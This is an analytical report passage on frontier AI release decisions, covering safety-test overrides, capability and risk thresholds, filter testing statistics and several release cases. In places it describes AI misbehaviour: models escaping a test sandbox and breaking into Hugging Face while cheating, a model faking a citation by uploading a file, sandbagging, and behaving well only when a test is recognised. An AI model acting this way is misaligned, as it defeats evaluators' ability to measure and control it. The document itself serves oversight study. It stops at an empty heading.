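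The result depends heavily on the loss from releasing an unsafe model. If that loss is only 20, the executives can override up to 56% of true alarms and still do better than the strict rule. If it is 1,000, the limit is about 1%, but the strict rule then loses 16.4 per model, so the company should release nothing until it has a better test. The limit also falls, from 11% to about 2%, if a false alarm only delays a safe model by a month and the loss from that delay is 1 instead of 5.

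Judgement could do more good among the models that pass. The two unsafe models that get through cause a loss of 200, more than twice what the company gives up on its 18 false alarms. This favours letting executives tighten the rule for a particular model but not relax it. Raising the pass mark may also help. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the safety margins that regulators' documents call for. If a stricter test failed 95% of unsafe models and 40% of safe ones, following it would yield 2.2 per model, slightly more than the skilled overrides, without requiring any skill.

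The example assumes that one model in ten is unsafe whatever the policy, so it leaves out the lesson of the flood plain. Engineers who expect an override may do less safety work. If that raised the share of unsafe models from 10% to just under 12%, even the skilled overrides would do no better than the strict rule did at 10%.

### Ways of limiting an override

A company can combine a fixed bar with judgment by making the test a default, so that a failure stops the release unless the people who want to go ahead prove that it was a false alarm. This suits a test that often fails safe models, provided that someone can find out why a particular model failed. Engineers might show, for example, that the testers used an account with the filter switched off by mistake. It also helps to write down what the rule is for, so that whoever hears the case can judge the exception against that purpose. *The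 Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends such statements for laws but acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well they work. The burden of proof will be easy to meet if the executives who want the launch also decide whether it has been met.

Requiring a second body to agree deals with that problem. Suppose the chief executive would wrongly override 30% of true alarms, and a safety board would independently do so at the same rate. Both would override only 9% of true alarms, which is below the limit of 11% if they also recognise every false alarm. If each recognises only 80% of false alarms, they jointly release 64% of them, the limit drops to about 7%, and the strict rule is again the better choice. The benefit also disappears if the board sees only the chief executive's briefing, since it will then tend to make the same mistakes. This design is best for decisions that are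 hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, where a few weeks' delay does little harm. It works badly when the decision cannot wait or when nobody outside the launch team understands the model.

A company can also let its executives override the test if they publish the decision and their reasons. This takes little effort and suits a model that the company can withdraw, because critics may notice a mistake in time for the company to correct it. Critics will find it much harder to judge from the company's record whether it decides well. At the rates in the example, a company that tests ten models a year would see fewer than one true alarm a year, so critics could need decades to learn whether the company overrides 5% of true alarms or 15%. They would have to judge the reasons instead, which is more useful if the company publishes them some days before the release. Publication is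 a poor choice when an honest explanation would teach attackers how to get past the filter, but the company could then give its reasons to a regulator in confidence.

The remaining design is a bar that expires on a fixed date unless the company renews it. This suits a test that is likely to go out of date, as the supercomputer limit did. Setting the date in advance also makes the company less likely to revise its bar just when a model is waiting for release. But renewal can become a formality, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that government agencies often treat periodic reviews as box-checking. The company also has to decide what happens if it misses the date. If the bar lapses, executives can release a model that would have failed by letting the date pass. If releases stop until there is a new bar, the people in the greatest hurry have the most reason to get one written,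 though somebody else should approve it.

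## Writing the safety and moral criteria

People can agree to follow a safety threshold and still disagree about where it is. The imagined company's rule depends on what counts as "real help" towards a biological weapon and on what it means for testers to get around a filter "reliably", and its engineers could argue at length about either. Such a rule could be a limit on risk, a limit on ability, a list of required safeguards or a demand for a convincing argument that the system is safe. Companies use all four, often in the same document.

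| Form | How the imagined rule might read | What a tester can check | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Release if the model adds less than one successful attack per thousand years | Very little directly | Whether the estimate is any good, and whether the limit is low enough |
| Capability threshold | Add protection if beginners get twice as far with the model as without it | The results of a trial | Whether the trial resembles making a real weapon |
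| Required safeguards | Release only with a filter, identity checks and constant monitoring | Whether each safeguard is running | Whether together they are enough |
| Required argument | Release if the safety team can make a strong case that attackers will gain little | Whether the evidence supports each step | Whether the case is strong |

The risk threshold comes closest to measuring what people care about, how likely the model is to cause a death, but it is the hardest to check. A safeguard is easy to check, but it matters only if it lowers that risk.

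### Limits on ability

Most companies begin their criteria with what the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can carry out the whole process itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, and it promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

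Anthropic also separates known weapons from new ones. Its lower threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model crosses the upper threshold if it can replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, on a well-funded team developing a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its thresholds more abstractly. Google traces the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and sets each critical capability level at "the minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause that harm. In April 2026 it added a lower tier of tracked capability levels for harms that are significant but not severe.

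The choice of comparison can matter more than the vagueness of words like "meaningful" and "significantly". OpenAI compares novices who have the model with novices who have the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's upper threshold uses the best models of 2023. If a company compared each model only with the previous one, a series of small improvements could eventually enable novices to make a weapon without any single model appearing to help much. A fixed date prevents this, but it makes the trial more artificial every year, because researchers have to keep the comparison group from using tools that everybody else uses daily.

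A company also has to decide which harms need a threshold. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2025 OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and moved it to other policies, whereas Google has a critical level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI has good reason to want harms it can measure, but its criteria would exclude a slow loss of trust in elections, no matter how far trust fell. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European law, does include manipulation, though the approach is only exploratory. It also covers incidents with just over 50 deaths, a much lower bar than the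 one OpenAI set in its own criteria.

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its wording to a difficult case. A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule this out for Astra, a then unreleased model. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The evidence in its *Path to Astra* (2026) included a full break-in through a hardened browser and a chain of flaws that gave an ordinary user complete control of a hardened operating system.

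One could argue about whether that counts as "many" systems. OpenAI had less need to settle the point, because it had already tightened its controls when it could not rule the level out. A vague threshold matters much less when a company treats doubtful cases as having crossed it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises a version that combines safeguards for training and deployment.

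### Doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic had to clarify the number in its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, the threshold referred to compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI was improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the former.

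An example in the policy shows how demanding that is. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power to train their models, and better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as effective, the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Because each year's growth multiplies the last, two normal years bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. A year in which progress doubles is therefore one with 81-fold growth, not 18-fold.

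If AI tools double the pace of work on algorithms but do not affect the supply of chips, algorithms improve 9-fold in the year instead of threefold, and effective scale grows 3 × 9 = 27-fold. That is only one and a half times the normal rate, because 27-fold growth normally takes a year and a half. To reach 81-fold growth without extra chips, algorithmic progress would have to run at three times its usual pace. Researchers might have to be far more than three times as productive to achieve this, because, as Anthropic notes, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the progress. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive could therefore be far below the threshold.

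The July revision ruled out cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, a chip shortage might have halved the usual rate of progress this year if AI tools hadn't kept it level. AI would then have doubled the rate compared with what would have happened without it, yet the trend might simply continue. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much AI help and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase.

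Each revision was needed because nobody can directly observe the runaway acceleration that Anthropic wants to detect. The company has to choose something measurable that usually accompanies it, and people keep finding cases in which one could occur without the other. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". More revisions seem likely, which is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to approve them.

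OpenAI chose a very different number for a similar danger. Its Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. If that pace lasted a year in Anthropic's example, effective scale would grow about 59,000-fold (9⁵). A company could meet Anthropic's definition long before it met OpenAI's speed test. However, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI attached a halt in development to its threshold.

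### Lists and arguments

The criterion has to specify what protection is enough once a model crosses a capability threshold. For models that could help with known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain particular measures. These include access controls, payments to outsiders who find vulnerabilities, and filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers (AI systems that screen requests and answers). GovAI counts these among the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends that developers "make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it.

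When a developer lists its safety measures, outsiders with access can check them. In November 2026 OpenAI published such a list for each stage from research to public release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction, which outsiders with access could time. But stopping a model quickly doesn't help if nobody notices that it needs stopping, and a list of measures doesn't show how likely people are to notice.

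Lists also become outdated. A filter as good as Anthropic's first classifiers may be adequate against today's attackers but not against people who have had three years to practise. Anthropic says it prefers arguments to lists for future levels of ability because of this sort of rigidity. It had already moved in that direction in October 2024, when it stopped relying on evaluations fixed in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also dropped a specified safety margin because evaluation science could not support confident predictions about how large the margin should be.

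Requiring a strong argument is a problem because people disagree about what makes one strong, as Anthropic acknowledges. A company can narrow the disagreement by breaking the argument into claims. OpenAI's framework gives examples: malicious users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, monitors will catch those who do before they can cause unacceptable harm, or nobody with access would use it that way. Critics can then challenge each claim with evidence specific to it. OpenAI also promises in its legal framework to record foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification for a release. The imagined company could write that its case lapses once outside testers get past the filter twice, a condition that has already been met.

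At the end of this process, OpenAI still has to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It reported that in tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, and there are other safeguards for when the model fails to refuse. But the framework gives no refusal rate to compare this with, so someone who thought Astra needed to reach 99% could not show from the text that OpenAI was wrong.

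### Limits on risk

Companies have often promised to keep risk acceptable without giving a number. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to keep risks "below acceptable levels", and Google still uses similar language. Google judges acceptability by the effectiveness of its safeguards, the scope of the release, past incidents and what other public models can do, and says the process will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

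xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did publish numbers. Under the framework that xAI (2025) issued in December, it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. xAI called both limits "risk acceptance criteria", but they measure behaviour, and a great deal has to happen between an answer and an attack.

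The protection the first limit gives depends on how people ask. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions, and each attempt has the same independent chance, someone who tries ten phrasings of a question has about a 40% chance of getting an answer. If a single trick works on every question, the average over ordinary questions is almost useless as a measure of protection. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post about an earlier version with the same limits, points out that xAI did not specify whether the 1 in 20 included attempts to trick the model.

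Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, exceeded the second limit. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI said the model's MASK results raised no serious concerns because people were unlikely to use it as a general assistant. The post objects that the limit had no exception for programming models. xAI may have been right about the danger, but then its criterion was wrong, and it should have changed it before the release. In June 2026, xAI published a new framework whose rules for accepting risk contain neither number. The final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" (xAI, 2026).

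A company could instead work backward from a limit on harm. Suppose that twenty groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 0.01% chance of success without the company's model and a 0.05% chance with it. The model then adds 20 × (0.0005 − 0.0001) = 0.008 successful attacks a year, or one every 125 years. If the company will accept no more than 0.001 added attacks a year, or one every thousand years, its safeguards have to prevent 0.007 of the 0.008, or 87.5% of the added attacks.

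The difficulty is that nobody knows the inputs. With everything else unchanged, the requirement varies with the model's effect on the chance of success:

| Chance of success with the model | Attacks added per year | Share that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.002 | 50% |
| 0.05% | 0.008 | 87.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.018 | 94.4% |
| 0.5% | 0.098 | 99.0% |

Well-informed people could disagree by more than the difference between the first and last rows. The model might also encourage more groups to try. If it raised the number of attempts from 20 to 40, it would add 0.018 attacks a year even at the original 0.05%, and the safeguards would have to remove 94.4%.

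Other companies complicate the limit further. Suppose ten companies sell similar models, each with safeguards that turn away 87.5% of attackers. If the safeguards fail independently, an attacker who tries all ten models has a 74% chance of getting help from at least one. The added risk is then about 0.006 attacks a year, six times the limit, even though each company can show that it met the limit on its own.

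### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators also had to divide a limit among many sources of risk, as the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems explains. Experience suggested that serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that failures in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that a new design might have a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided this rate equally among them, which allowed each type of failure to happen about once per billion flight hours.

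A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can establish this failure rate by flying a prototype. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the number of backups. If two independent parts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. An AI company cannot multiply the failure rates of two filters as easily, because filters, unlike hydraulic pumps, face attackers who will look for a request that gets past both.

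The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined its 1986 safety goals by the risk to people living near reactors. The average person there should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Americans had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal came to about 5 in 10 million. Engineers find it easier to work with a related target of no more than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. With more than ninety reactors in the country, that target allows about one case a century.

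The commission issued its goals as a policy statement, not a regulation, so even in a mature industry the headline numbers mostly guide decisions rather than determine them. They are still more useful than a promise of acceptable risk, because an engineer can show that a design misses them. The 0.1% figure also reflects a moral position, that nuclear power should add very little to the dangers people already face, and a public body adopted it after inviting comments.

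AI companies do not have the data to make a number like 0.001 a reliable test by itself, but they could publish the calculation behind a release. If the imagined company's case depended on the first row of the table, a biologist who believed the third row would then know what to object to.

### Moral criteria

A company has to decide how much danger it may impose on other people. It can't choose between a limit of 0.001 and one of 0.01 by arithmetic alone, and the usual moral criteria help less than they appear to.

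A common legal standard is that nobody should create an "unreasonable risk". In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose that waiting a month for a better filter would cost the imagined company and its customers $20 million, and that a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage. The filter would prevent an expected 0.007 successful attacks a year, so a month without it has an expected cost of 0.007 ÷ 12 × $10 billion, or about $5.8 million. Under Hand's test, the company may release the model without waiting. If an attack would do $100 billion of damage, the expected cost is about $58 million and the company has to wait.

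The answer thus depends on what the damage is worth, including the value of each life lost. Hand's test also treats a dollar lost by the company as equal to a dollar lost by anyone else, even though the company chose the risk and would collect the revenue. Some uses of "unreasonable risk" leave costs out. A 1976 American law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to restrict chemicals that posed an unreasonable risk, and in 1991 a federal court overturned most of the agency's ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had not justified the costs. In 2016 Congress told the agency to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs, and to consider them only when choosing what to do about it. Someone who writes "unreasonable risk" into a release condition without specifying whether costs count leaves that important question to the reader.

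A second kind of criterion is that the benefits must justify the risks. Anthropic promises to explain this in its risk reports, and Google may accept less protection for a model's weights if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Both leave open which benefits count. When Anthropic argues that rivals pose similar dangers anyway, it may count advancing the frontier and its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy as benefits. These could be real benefits, but a company that believes it is more responsible than its rivals can use them to justify almost any release. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report when the argument about rivals plays a major role.

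People could agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether to release a model. If the model would help find treatments that save a thousand lives a year, but would cause ten deaths a year on average, someone who adds up lives would release it. Someone else may object that the ten never agreed to the risk and might gain nothing from the treatments. That objection can't rule out all risk to strangers, since it would then forbid driving too, so anyone who makes it needs a threshold for acceptable risk. The word "justified" does not imply either view, so a company that uses it has to choose between them or find a compromise.

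Honesty seems easier to define, because a test can compare what a model says with what it appears to believe. MASK does roughly this, but a model can also mislead people by leaving things out, or by flattering them, which xAI measures separately. Judging whether an omission is dishonest requires deciding what the user was entitled to know. xAI placed its honesty test under loss of control, which suggests that it cared about lying mainly as a sign that people might lose the ability to direct the model. A limit of one half might make sense as a warning of that risk, though a generous one, but it is very hard to defend as a standard for how a company's product may treat its customers.

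The simplest moral criterion is a list of forbidden uses. xAI's 2025 framework listed steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, from planning to laboratory methods, that its models should not substantially help with. xAI drew up the list with specialists from organisations including SecureBio and RAND. With such a ban, the company does not have to weigh benefits each time, unless it allows exceptions. xAI could allow answers to vetted users and answers that anyone could easily find on the internet, so someone has to decide who is trustworthy and what is easy to find. Lists also become contentious when the customer is a government with its own view of legitimate uses, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A forbidden use becomes a release condition only if the company holds the model back until it reliably refuses to help with that use.

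Whoever makes the release decision fills these gaps with their own values. At Anthropic, the decision usually belongs to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. At OpenAI, it belongs to the leadership, which can accept or reject the recommendations of an internal safety group. Both companies consult outside experts, which should improve their estimates, but expertise in virology, for example, gives someone no special authority to judge how many deaths the benefits of a better coding assistant would justify. The nuclear commission was not necessarily wiser about such questions, but it answered to elected officials, and people who lived near the reactors could object in public before it chose a number.

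### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had set a quantitative limit on the risk it would tolerate, specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, or described a systematic way of looking for risks nobody had thought of.

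These scores are low, and the missing risk limits explain why so many frameworks use words like "acceptable". The scores are a better guide to what companies have written than to how safe they are, because a company's document can be better or worse than its safety practices. It is also hard to tell a useful number from a poor one with a checklist. The scores are also somewhat dated, since Anthropic, Google and xAI all revised their frameworks in 2026. xAI has moved further from what the researchers wanted on numerical limits, and Anthropic has replaced its promise of acceptable risk with a promise to explain its reasoning.

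### A shared yardstick

When every company writes its own thresholds, outsiders cannot easily tell whose are stricter. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring ability by perplexity.

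Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. The model reads a passage and, before each new word or part of a word, assigns probabilities to what might come next. If it gives the correct continuation a probability of 1 in 8 every time, its perplexity is 8, and if that probability rises to 1 in 4, its perplexity falls to 4. In general, if a passage has N parts and the model gives the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is the product of those probabilities raised to the power −1/N. Perplexity is attractive as a shared capability threshold because it is a single number that companies can easily calculate on the same text, especially given Anthropic's struggle to define a doubling of progress.

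Four days later, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity does not measure much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for doing tasks well. It can make the model much better at writing software or finding security flaws without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep making its models more capable.

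The objection that developers could game the limit is also persuasive. A developer could make a model spread its probabilities more evenly, which would worsen its perplexity without changing its most likely answer, so the model would keep much of its usefulness. An agreed limit would need inspectors who could detect such tricks and a shared set of test passages that nobody had trained on.

Using perplexity to measure how far AI has moved beyond people also has a problem. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that even fairly small models of the time predicted text better than people did. Those models were far worse than people at most other things, so human-level perplexity is not a natural limit. Companies would have to choose a figure by looking at what models with that perplexity could do.

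Perplexity might still work as an industry-wide tripwire for identifying new models that are different enough to need a fresh examination. It is much less suited to deciding whether to release a particular model, because two models can predict ordinary text equally well even if only one has learned virology. The imagined company needs to know whether its own model has learned it.

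## Testing a model and deciding on its release

After finding out what its model has learned, the imagined company still has to test the filter, estimate how much danger remains, and present the evidence to someone who can refuse Thursday's launch. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published procedures for doing this, and the two are similar enough to describe together.

### From threats to a decision

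Testers start with a threat model, a description of how a person or the AI itself could cause a particular harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, approves its threat models. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and whether it can do practical tasks such as ordering materials online. A company is unlikely to test for a danger it has not thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

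Evaluators then try to draw out the model's full ability, a step known as elicitation. At OpenAI, they use the most capable settings, the best supporting software they have and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI planned to publish the weights, evaluators might also retrain the model, since anyone who downloaded it could do the same. OpenAI still regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

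Leaving out a simple technique when testing a model can make it look much weaker than it is. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which lets the model try several times and keeps the best answer. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But a model that succeeds at a task 4% of the time will usually fail a single attempt, and if its attempts are independent, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 50.

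Much of this testing is automated. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. A model that scores lower can go ahead without further tests of its ability. If the advisory group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a trial by outside experts. Along with the scores, the group considers how good the tests were and anything else it knows about the model.

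Removing a model's refusals makes a test more realistic but also more dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of hacking ability. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the test involved versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, along with a more capable unreleased model. The models escaped from an isolated environment and, while trying to cheat on the test, broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosted the answers. Developers therefore need safeguards during testing as well as at launch.

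If the model turns out to have a dangerous ability, the company tests its protections. OpenAI lists the ways the harm could happen, chooses safeguards against each, and decides how to measure the safeguards and how well they must work. It puts the results in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable weaknesses in the evidence. Its advisory group also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose. Anthropic estimates the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and has to make any argument about competitors separately.

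The resulting document may be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic's regular risk reports cover all its public models together, and the company separately analyses any new public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

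Other people then look for mistakes. Anthropic asks its staff to find gaps in a draft and usually consults trusted outsiders too. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims. Two of these are that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to do so.

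According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see some of the source code, training data and monitoring systems that OpenAI's own researchers use. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and chooses which employees it may speak to. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms let reviewers expose a weak argument but give them no vote on the release.

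Neither company lets its safety staff make the final decision. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend a release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards, and the company's leadership then accepts or rejects the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, but if the case depends heavily on the risks that competitors pose, both bodies must approve the report first.

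Safety work continues after release, partly because users will try things the testers did not. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for people trying to carry out cyberattacks, make biological weapons or copy its models. An investigator can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter that checks one request at a time cannot do. OpenAI promises that if it finds good evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, it will check the evidence and reconsider whether its safeguards are sufficient.

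### What a passed test proves

Suppose testers attack a filter n times and it stops every attack. If the filter lets through a fraction p of attacks, and the trials are independent, the chance that it stops all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper bound is about 3/n.

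| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Failures still possible in a million attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 60 | about 95 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 475 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,750 | 1,000 |

A filter worse than the 1-in-1,000 limit would fail at least once in at least 95% of 3,000-trial runs. This is different from saying that a filter with a clean run has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. Testers also have to count the runs that went badly. If engineers try ten versions of a filter, each of which lets through 1 attack in 20, and run 60 trials on each, they have about a 38% chance of getting at least one clean run. The company could then release that version on the strength of its result, even though it is no better than the others.

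The imagined company's testers got past its filter twice. If the engineers fixed both holes and the old attacks then all failed, this would show only that the repair works against the attacks it was designed to stop. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, the testers need about 3,000 new attempts. At two hours per serious attempt, a skilled person would need 6,000 hours, or about three years of work. The company could generate attacks automatically, but they may not be independent. If the 3,000 attacks are 100 variations on each of 30 tricks, and the variations tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have closer to 30 trials and can rule out only a failure rate above about 10%.

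Real attackers weaken the inference further, because they look for whatever the testers missed. When one of them finds a trick that works, others can copy it. Even if a filter stopped 99.9% of attacks in the week of the test, it might stop almost none from people who have read about a new method. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will always meet its own standard for biological weapons, because of "continually adaptive attackers". Continuing to pay people to find new attacks helps with this, but running more trials of the old kind doesn't.

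Clean trials are weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Of 3,000 clean trials, only 300 are evidence about how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in that case is about 1%, not 0.1%. If it recognises every test, even a million clean trials provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The company will rarely know how many tests the model recognised. If a model performs differently in evaluations than in real use, which is called sandbagging, OpenAI plans to find ways to overcome this or to assume that the model is as capable as it could plausibly be.

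A model can also cheat on a test without hiding its ability. In October 2025 OpenAI tested whether a model could cite public data. The model could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and tried to cite it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A test that checked only whether the citation matched an online file could have counted this as a success.

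Long tasks give a model more opportunities to do something wrong. If it has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding its permissions at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps. Testers who watched only short tasks might never see it happen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations. Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) reports that the company then allowed limited internal use again.

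A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. Two successful attacks are enough to show that people can get past the imagined company's filter. If every attack fails, the result is evidence only about attacks like the ones the testers tried.

### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the lower of the two thresholds for automating AI research in its policy at the time. This threshold concerned the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how it had reduced them.

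Anthropic admitted that ruling out this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had stated the criterion in advance, but deciding whether the model met it required general judgment. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make that judgment.

Anthropic had also made a commitment that depended less on this judgment. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. The report addressed much the same danger as the affirmative case would have, so a mistake about the threshold would have mattered less. Outsiders could read the public version and dispute its reasoning, but they could not repeat the subjective assessments that had kept the model below the threshold.

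This was a sensible way to handle a doubtful case, and less disruptive than delaying a model. Doing the same would be harder if crossing the threshold required a pause, because a company cannot pause as a precaution and also release the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their own software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Anthropic stressed the cybersecurity risks and said it would release the model only in phases. Anthropic's published thresholds did not require this, because they covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks by users. Its leaders therefore had to decide without a threshold how dangerous the model was and what to do about it.

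Outsiders could check more of the evidence in this case because some had access to the model. The Decoder reports that independent groups and companies confirmed some of the risks. According to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, Anthropic held the model back because it was too good at finding dormant software bugs. An organisation with access can test this ability fairly directly by running the model on its own software and checking whether the reported bugs are real.

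Even with the danger confirmed, the case for a limited release depended on how much a head start would help defenders. If a flaw takes a month to repair, giving defenders the model a month before attackers could prevent a great deal of harm, but the head start is worth much less if organisations take a year to install the repair or a rival is about to release a similar model. Anthropic could estimate these factors, but a threshold for hacking ability would not have accounted for them. The company later released Fable, a public model of the same class, with specific security guidelines.

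### GPT-6.1 Astra

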